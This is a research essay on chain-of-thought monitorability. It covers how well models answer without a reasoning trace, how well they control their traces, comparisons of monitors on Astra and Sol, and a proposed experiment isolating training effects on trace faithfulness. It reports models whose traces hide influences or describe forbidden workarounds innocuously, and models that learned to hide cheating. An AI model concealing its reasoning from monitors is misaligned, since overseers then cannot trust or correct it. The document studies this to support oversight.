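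OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over two orders of magnitude. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks and tested each at several levels of effort. It measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, the AIME 2025 maths contest and Codeforces programming problems. A small model that reasoned at length could come close to the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, using the small model this way takes extra computation, and its capability is slightly lower than the large model's would be with longer reasoning. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

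Because every model in the family had the same kind of reinforcement learning, elicitation can't explain the differences between them. But the model that was easier to monitor was smaller and also wrote longer traces, so the comparison doesn't show how much size would matter if the traces were equally long. The monitor could also read all of the model's messages, so some of the smaller model's advantage may have come from text outside the trace. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are large enough to matter.

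The confounding may not matter to a developer who makes this trade, since both changes come together, but it matters a great deal to anyone comparing elicitation methods. A small model trained with reinforcement learning and a large chat model could differ in monitorability by about as much as two members of this family do, even though those two had the same training.

### Perplexity and what a model can do without a trace

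Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do in its activations. A more direct measure of pretraining is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(x_k \mid x_{<k})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones.

Lower perplexity would plausibly come with more no-trace capability, because much human text gives results without the working. A web page might contain the sentence "The cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20, bought 6 and ended the day with 9." To give the 9 a high probability, a model has to do the arithmetic before it reaches that token, without writing down the intermediate 3. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning to do such calculations without written steps.

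In a November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how four parts of a model's development affect two proxies for monitorability, no-trace capability and controllability (a model's ability to shape its trace when told to). Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-trace capability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. draganover asks every frontier developer to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-trace capability for its own models, as OpenAI has.

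draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends the text through some of its layers more than once before producing a token. That would let it do more operations in sequence without writing out intermediate steps. But Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

AISI measured no-trace capability with competition maths problems, rated by how long they take a person. A model's score is the human solving time at which it gets half the problems right without writing any reasoning. OpenAI published scores in September 2026 of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, 凤凰网科技 reported about 40 minutes for Astra and about 6 for the best earlier model. Astra's score is therefore roughly seven to nine times as high. AISI warned in September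 that the estimate might be too high because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data. A model can give a memorised answer without a trace, but memorisation would not help it with new problems.

Models' ability to solve tasks without a reasoning trace rose alongside other changes that make oversight harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on its tests of frontier models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

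These measurements link the base model to the argument from necessity, because whether a problem is hard enough to need a trace depends on the model solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol would usually have to write out steps to solve a maths problem that would take a strong student 15 minutes, while Astra could often solve it without them. An early-answering test on such problems would probably give Astra a lower reliance score, even if OpenAI had trained both models to write traces in the same way. A question set hard enough to make last year's models use their traces may therefore be too easy for this year's.

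Choosing base models with equal perplexity would reduce this problem without removing it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, with base-model perplexity held constant, open-weight reasoning models' scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He attributes the gains mainly to advances after pretraining. His estimate concerns overall capability, not faithfulness or no-trace capability, but it shows that models with equally good base models can still differ greatly in what they can do.

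### Control over the trace

OpenAI's other proxy, controllability, is less closely tied to the base model. The test suite contains more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. AISI's own test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Control still weakens considerably as traces get longer.

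One example shows both control over the trace and the ability to answer without it. OpenAI asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Astra's trace described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and its answer was correct. The trace plainly had no part in finding the name. But the question only requires recalling a fact, so nobody should expect a model to need a trace to answer it.

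OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reinforcement learning reduces control, whereas the November study found that it can increase control. Both results may hold for the models tested. If the November result holds more widely, part of the decline in monitorability would come from training after pretraining, so the base model can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI describes the two proxies as imperfect. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning and use it, and one that can disguise its trace on request may never do so unasked. High scores on both proxies therefore suggest that a model may be able to produce uninformative traces, but finding out whether its ordinary traces are uninformative requires testing them.

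### Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI ran such tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, using Guan and colleagues' suite with three additions and Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the trace, Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap was smaller for long traces. Astra also scored lower when the monitor could read everything the model wrote. When the monitor saw only actions and final outputs, it did better on Astra than on Sol.

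OpenAI attributes most of the gap to length. Astra's traces are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often omit or weaken the evidence that a monitor needs. At medium effort its traces are much shorter than Sol's, and it scores lower on almost every test. On three of the tests, including one with impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares long traces of equal length.

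Matching traces by length is imperfect because each model was tested at several effort levels, and traces of equal length may reflect high effort for Astra but low effort for Sol. The result still suggests that Astra's traces can be about as informative as Sol's on these tests when they are long enough. In normal use they often aren't, and OpenAI thinks Astra has less need to write down its reasoning and less tendency to do so.

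Length doesn't fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because the difference remained among short traces of equal length from the coding test. Part of it came from how the monitor separated suspicious cases from innocent ones, but Astra's traces also tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's more openly described it as bypassing the rule.

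Astra remained worse even with long traces on two other tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that came with a patient's opinion. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of that information, as in the invented trace about a separate delivery of apples.

On the patient-opinion test, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, even though Astra's traces were less informative. This fits poorly with the private-workspace argument, which predicts that models are more open in ungraded traces than in graded replies, but it doesn't refute it, because Astra's traces may still have disclosed more than its replies. The result does show that one model can disclose more than another in its replies and less in its traces.

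This evidence does not identify the cause of the decline, because the tests compare only the finished models, and Astra and Sol may differ in pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data. The base model is a likely cause of the shorter traces, since capability without a trace increased greatly. It is a less convincing explanation for the two tests on which long traces still concealed the influence, because the models never needed to name a patient's opinion to compute an answer.

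### What remains of the differences between methods

These rival explanations are hardest to rule out in comparisons between models from different companies. The 12 models Young tested disclosed hints at very different rates, but they also had different base models and could write traces of very different lengths. The same problem affects Basu and Chakraborty's claim about reinforcement learning and reliance, which the o4-mini results already make doubtful.

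DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model and answered the same questions, so neither perplexity nor difficulty explains the 52-point gap in how often they disclose the professor's opinion. Trace length could explain much of it. Readers do see the cue disclosed more often in R1's traces, but the gap is weak evidence that R1 is more likely than V3 to disclose a cue in the same amount of text.

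R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also share a base model, yet without a trace the distilled model did far worse on CommonsenseQA. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model answers without a trace, and later training can lower that ability as well as raise it. The distilled model may rely more on its trace because it starts out uncertain, but distillation probably caused that uncertainty. The uncertainty would then help explain how distillation increases reliance on the trace, and wouldn't be a reason to dismiss the effect.

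Experiments that change one thing in one model are the least open to these rival explanations. Gema and colleagues changed disclosure by moving a cue, and Nguyen and colleagues changed it in Gemma 3 12B by steering, both without changing the questions or weights. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B from the same weights with the same reinforcement learning method, but monitorability rose almost three times as much with instruction-following data as with maths data. Changes in trace length may have contributed to these effects, but differences in the base model or the questions can't have caused them.

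Task difficulty and how well models answer without a trace could plausibly explain most of the published differences in how much models rely on their traces. Both factors change this reliance by large amounts, and few experiments show that an elicitation method increases it by a comparable amount on the same questions. The clearest exceptions come from training aimed at the trace itself. For example, after such training, Hong and colleagues' models more often followed the partial products they had written in multiplication problems.

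Length, difficulty and the base model less easily explain differences in how often models disclose a cue. A model can name a cue in a few words however capable it is, and both training and the cue's position have changed how often models do so with the base model held constant. Of the three, researchers have most often left length uncontrolled. Anwar and colleagues' length control addresses this best so far, but they used a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned to hide its cheating.

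## An experiment that would isolate the effect of elicitation

Researchers could separate elicitation from most of these rival explanations by applying every method to the same starting model and testing each version on the same questions. Nobody has done this for all the methods, so this experiment is a proposal. It includes a silent control, as Russo and colleagues advise.

### Five sets of weights and five test conditions

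The experiment starts from one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. The best choice is probably a model that can follow simple instructions but has not been trained on preferences or long reasoning traces. A raw pretrained model would be a purer starting point, but it might not follow the prompts that the experiment compares.

Researchers would keep the original weights and train four other versions of the model. They would train the first to reproduce its own successful traces and the second on a stronger model's traces. They would train the third with outcome-based reinforcement learning and the fourth with the same method plus a trace reward.

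They would then test all five versions in five conditions: answering at once, a neutral prompt to think step by step, a prompt to justify every step and list influences, worked examples, and a steering vector in place of the instruction. That makes 25 combinations. Nine of them are the main arms of the experiment, namely the original weights in every condition and each trained version with the neutral prompt. Eight comparisons between these arms matter most:

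| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt and silent answer | Whether the model writes a trace |
| Prompt to explain and neutral prompt | The demand for reasons |
| Worked examples and neutral prompt | Steps to imitate, with the weights unchanged |
| Steering and neutral prompt | An edit to the activations in place of an instruction |
| Training on own traces and original weights | Practice on text the model could already write |
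| Distillation and training on own traces | Another model's reasoning |
| Outcome-based RL and training on own traces | Learning from failures, and from new attempts as the model changes |
| RL with and without a trace reward | Grading of the trace |

The other 16 combinations require no further training. They include a silent control for each trained version, and they show whether a prompt still works after training, since it may not. Hase and Potts couldn't test their prompts meant to make reasoning more faithful on GPT-OSS-120B, because instructions generally don't change how that model reasons.

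All four trained versions should train on the same questions. A reward for admitting cues requires cues in the training data, so the other versions need those cues too. The cues should point to the right answer no more often than chance. The test should use different kinds of cue from those in training.

The difficulty of the training questions and the limit on trace length also have to be the same. When Xiong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, its average monitorability score was 0.39 with easy problems and 0.21 with hard ones. Raising the length limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Researchers could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of the training method.

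The trace reward needs a pilot study. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded vision-language models only for correct answers with consistent traces, training collapsed onto shortcuts. Another candidate is the mutual-information reward from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which doesn't give the model a particular monitor to learn to evade. Whichever reward is used, the arm would test only that reward.

### The closest existing studies

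Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, made the cleanest comparison so far between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a model's own successful solutions. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same counting problems and the same program to check answers. Before training, he registered his predictions and the results that would refute them. He ran each method three times on each set of problems. For each set, he tried nine settings for fine-tuning and only one for reinforcement learning, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain fine-tuning's lower score.

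Reinforcement learning was 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate. Chaudhry also ran two controls to test whether any reward would raise accuracy. Accuracy was 67.3% before training. It fell to 63.7% when any clearly stated answer was rewarded, right or wrong, and to 47.7% when answers were rewarded at random. Chaudhry didn't measure faithfulness, so nobody knows how the two methods affected the traces. The proposed experiment should include both controls. If disclosure rises as much under random rewards as under rewards for correct answers, learning to answer correctly isn't the cause.

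Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, came closer to covering the full range of methods. They trained nine versions of one small model with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or DPO, and also steered the original. Steering recovered 35% of DPO's gain. But they studied whether a model relies on its prompt over its memory, not whether its traces are faithful, and their training methods also differed in data and budget.

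Fu, Li and colleagues did study traces, and trained three versions of each model from the same checkpoint. They had no silent, prompted or steered arm, ran each method with one random seed and, as they acknowledge, did not match the training conditions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* has a nearly factorial design. It crosses three starting versions of Llama 3.2 3B with fine-tuning on solutions with or without traces, followed by reinforcement learning. However, it defines "faithfulness" as the steps logically supporting the answer, and a memorised solution to the apples puzzle would also meet that definition.

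Commercial models can't fill these gaps, partly because of the accidental grading of traces that Redwood Research described.

### Did elicitation change the process?

The experiment should test reactivity and veridicality separately, as psychologists do.

Accuracy alone is a weak test of reactivity, because two arms with equal scores can make different errors. A model that answers 27 to the apples problem without writing a trace and 29 when it writes one is wrong both times, but probably for different reasons. Researchers should therefore compare the arms' answers to each question, including the wrong answers.

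Having a model answer without a trace is a weaker control than having a person work silently, because it takes away the model's working memory. It can also differ from what the model was trained to do, as it probably did for the distilled model that scored 19% on common-sense questions without a trace. If that model's answers with a trace were compared only with its answers without one, the trace would look essential.

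Russo and colleagues pretested their problems and kept those that 50% to 90% of people got right, which left room for talking to help or harm. Researchers could similarly select two blocks of questions based on the original model's performance. The first would contain questions that the model gets right as often when it answers silently as when it writes out its reasoning, so silent answering is a realistic alternative to writing. The second would contain problems that the model can't solve silently. For these, the silent arm shows only how much writing helps, and the neutral prompt is the better baseline for the other methods.

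Measuring activations can detect changes that don't show up in the answers. For example, a probe could estimate whether the model represents the leftover 3 apples before it writes anything. Researchers would have to check the probe separately in each trained version, since training might move the feature it detects. Encouragingly, Gupta and Gupta found that the direction in their starting model closely matched the corresponding directions in four trained versions (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.98), though they studied a different behaviour.

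### Does the trace reflect the process that ran?

Veridicality is easier to test when researchers know the possible routes to the answer, as they do with multiplication. Suppose a model works out 47 × 36 by writing the partial products 282 and 1,410, and the experimenter changes 282 to 285 before the model adds them. A total of 1,695 means that the model used the written number, while 1,692 suggests that it got the answer some other way.

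Hong and colleagues used this test to label examples for their multiplication probe. For each problem, they recorded what the probe detected and what the trace displayed, before and after training. With DPO on Qwen3-8B, the largest shift in multiplication (7.6%) was from displaying the written method without using it to both displaying and using it, which is a change in the process. On two-step factual questions, the largest shift (21.0%) was from displaying an unused strategy to not displaying it, which is a change in the report. Keeping the same records for every arm of the experiment would separate reactivity from veridicality.

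A trace doesn't need to contain every step to pass. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the trace. The scoring should focus on steps that distinguish one way of reaching the answer from another.

Arithmetic can't show whether a model admits a social influence, so the experiment also needs cue tests. Each question would appear without a cue, with a cue, and with a neutral sentence of similar length, because any added text changes some answers by chance. Even then, nobody can tell which individual answers the cue caused. Let $R$ be the smallest share of suggested answers that the cue must have caused, and let $t$ be the share of suggested answers that a monitor flags. Fu, Li and colleagues prove that the monitor's detection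 rate $r$ on the answers the cue really caused lies between two limits:

$$\max\left(0,\frac{t+R-1}{R}\right)\le r\le \min\left(1,\frac{t}{R}\right)$$

In the earlier example, where a cue raised the suggested answer from 25% to 85% of attempts, $R$ was 0.71. If the monitor flags 60% of those answers, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 43% to 85%. If the cue instead raises the suggested answer from 2% to 62%, the range at the same flag rate narrows to 59% to 62%. Cues should therefore point to options that the model almost never chooses without the cue. Using the upper or lower limit of the range can also reverse a result. In one of Fu, Li and colleagues' tests, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.22.

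### Matching the arms without creating a new bias

Comparing only traces of equal length, or only answers that both arms got right, can introduce a bias, because training affects both length and accuracy. Suppose a model trained with reinforcement learning writes 500 tokens on easy questions, while the original model writes that much only on hard ones. Matching traces at 500 tokens would then compare the trained model on easy questions with the original model on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues found that models were more monitorable on easier questions, so the trained model could look more monitorable even if training had not made it so.

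A better approach is to report the unmatched difference first, since readers of the traces would see that difference. Researchers could then assign several token budgets at random, use the same budgets in every arm and compare answers to the same question. The budgets need to be large enough that few traces are cut off. On Chaudhry's harder problems, his limit cut off 20% to 55% of the reinforcement-learning models' solutions, and he drew no conclusions from those results. To match accuracy, researchers could compare checkpoints with the same score, but an early checkpoint from one method may have had much less training than a late one from another.

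Cue tests have the selection problem described earlier, because each arm has its own set of changed answers. Gupta and Gupta avoided a similar problem by choosing their questions with the original model and using the same set for every version. When they let the set vary under steering, one estimate was off by a factor of four. A fixed set isn't quite enough for measuring disclosure, because a cue that changed the original model's answer may not change a trained model's. The main analysis should therefore use questions on which the cue changed the answer in every arm that writes a trace. These questions may be unusual, perhaps because all the models were unsure about them, so researchers should also report disclosure and undisclosed cue use for each arm's full set.

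A cue can appear by chance to have changed an arm's answers. To guard against this, Guan and colleagues run each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it, then use 60% of the runs to decide whether the cue had an effect and the other 40% to score the traces. If they used the same runs for both, the chance variation that made a question qualify would also inflate the measured effect. An apparent fall in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs turned out to be an artefact of this kind. With the new method, too few questions qualified to compute a score.

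### How many questions and training runs

Suppose one arm discloses the cue in 40% of the answers it changed and another in 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.5-0.4)^2}\approx 385$$

cue-changed answers. If cues change one answer in ten, that means about 3,850 prompts per arm. Correcting for all eight planned comparisons (by dividing the 5% level by eight) raises the requirement to about 630 changed answers, or 6,300 prompts.

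Restricting the analysis to shared questions, where the cue changes the answer in every arm, requires more prompts. If only 3% of questions qualify, getting 385 shared questions would take about 12,800 prompts. Pairing reduces this number because two arms answering the same question will often both disclose the cue or both omit it. If they differ on 30% of the shared questions, about 235 shared questions are enough, which would take roughly 7,800 prompts.

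These figures assume one scored answer per question. Thirty answers to the same question are not independent observations, so the analysis has to cluster by question. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) did this for 340 questions with about 3.8 traces per question, and its margins of error barely changed. That may not hold for 30 answers per question from the same model.

Each method needs several training runs, however many questions the experiment asks. Two runs of the same method can produce different models, so comparing a single run of each method can't show whether a difference comes from the method or from chance. In Gupta and Gupta's study, one form of reinforcement learning improved their measure by 3.6 points in a single run, but by an average of 1.7 over four runs. Nobody has a good estimate of how much disclosure varies between runs. If the standard deviation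 were 5 points, detecting a 10-point difference would take about six runs of each method, with 385 changed answers from each run. The four trained versions would then need 24 training runs, which is realistic for a small model but not for a frontier one. Repeating the experiment on a second base model would double that number.

### Combining results from many studies

A cheaper alternative is to pool existing studies. The 2011 meta-analysis of thinking aloud was useful mainly because it separated plain thinking aloud from instructions to explain. A similar analysis of models could ask which features of a study predict the size of its effect. For comparison $i$ in study $s$, let $d_i$ be the difference in disclosure between two methods applied to the same base model. A simple version is

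$$d_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{need}_i+\beta_2\,\text{length}_i+\beta_3\,\text{cue}_i+u_s+\varepsilon_i$$

where "need" is how much writing a trace improves accuracy, "length" is the difference in trace length, and "cue" marks the kind of cue. The term $u_s$ allows for whatever is peculiar to a study, such as its judge, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error.

This analysis can suggest explanations but can't replace the experiment. Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to be newer and to write longer traces, so the data may not vary enough to separate the effects of training, model age and trace length. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates also differed greatly across three studies, which shows how much the results can depend on the study. Russo and colleagues worried that psychologists who found reactive reports might not publish them, and companies might also withhold unwelcome results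 about their own models. Pooling would work much better if every study published the number of prompts, changed answers and disclosures for each arm.

### Results that would count against each answer

Researchers should set the thresholds before training anything. Chaudhry did this, and his results contradicted his prediction that selecting more informative problems would recover most of reinforcement learning's advantage. A reasonable threshold for a real difference here is 10 percentage points in the same direction on both base models. Showing that two arms are practically equal, say within 5 points, takes more data, about 1,700 changed answers per arm, or 17,000 prompts.

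It would count strongly against the claim that reinforcement learning makes traces more faithful if outcome-based training lowered disclosure or left it within 5 points of the original model's. A rise that also appeared with random rewards would be only weak evidence for the claim. If the rise disappeared at equal token budgets, readers would still benefit from it, but the traces' length would explain it better than their privacy.

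The broad claim that **later training weakens the link between trace and answer** covers every kind of later training, so one solid counterexample would refute it. The distilled model would be a counterexample if it followed altered steps more often than the original model does, on problems that both need to work through in writing, and disclosed cues at least as often. None of the nine arms tests the narrower claim that preference training causes the weakening. Testing that would require a sixth set of weights, trained on human preferences from the same checkpoint.

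**The task and the base model matter more than the method.** A 10-point difference between methods on the same questions would count against this answer, especially if the trained versions could solve equally hard problems without a trace. If only the trace reward produced such a difference, the answer could still hold for the ordinary methods. Finding no significant difference would confirm the answer only if the arms also passed the test of practical equality.

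The claim that the question has no single answer would look much less plausible if altered steps, cue tests and problems with known routes all ranked the methods in the same order. The more radical view that traces are not reports would look weaker if models still answered 1,695 when someone changed 282 to 285, even late in a long run of outcome-based training. That answer follows from the altered number, so the written numbers would still have their ordinary meaning in the computation. If a copy fine-tuned on traces from the wrong questions did as well as one trained on matching traces, the content of the training traces would matter less than it appears to.
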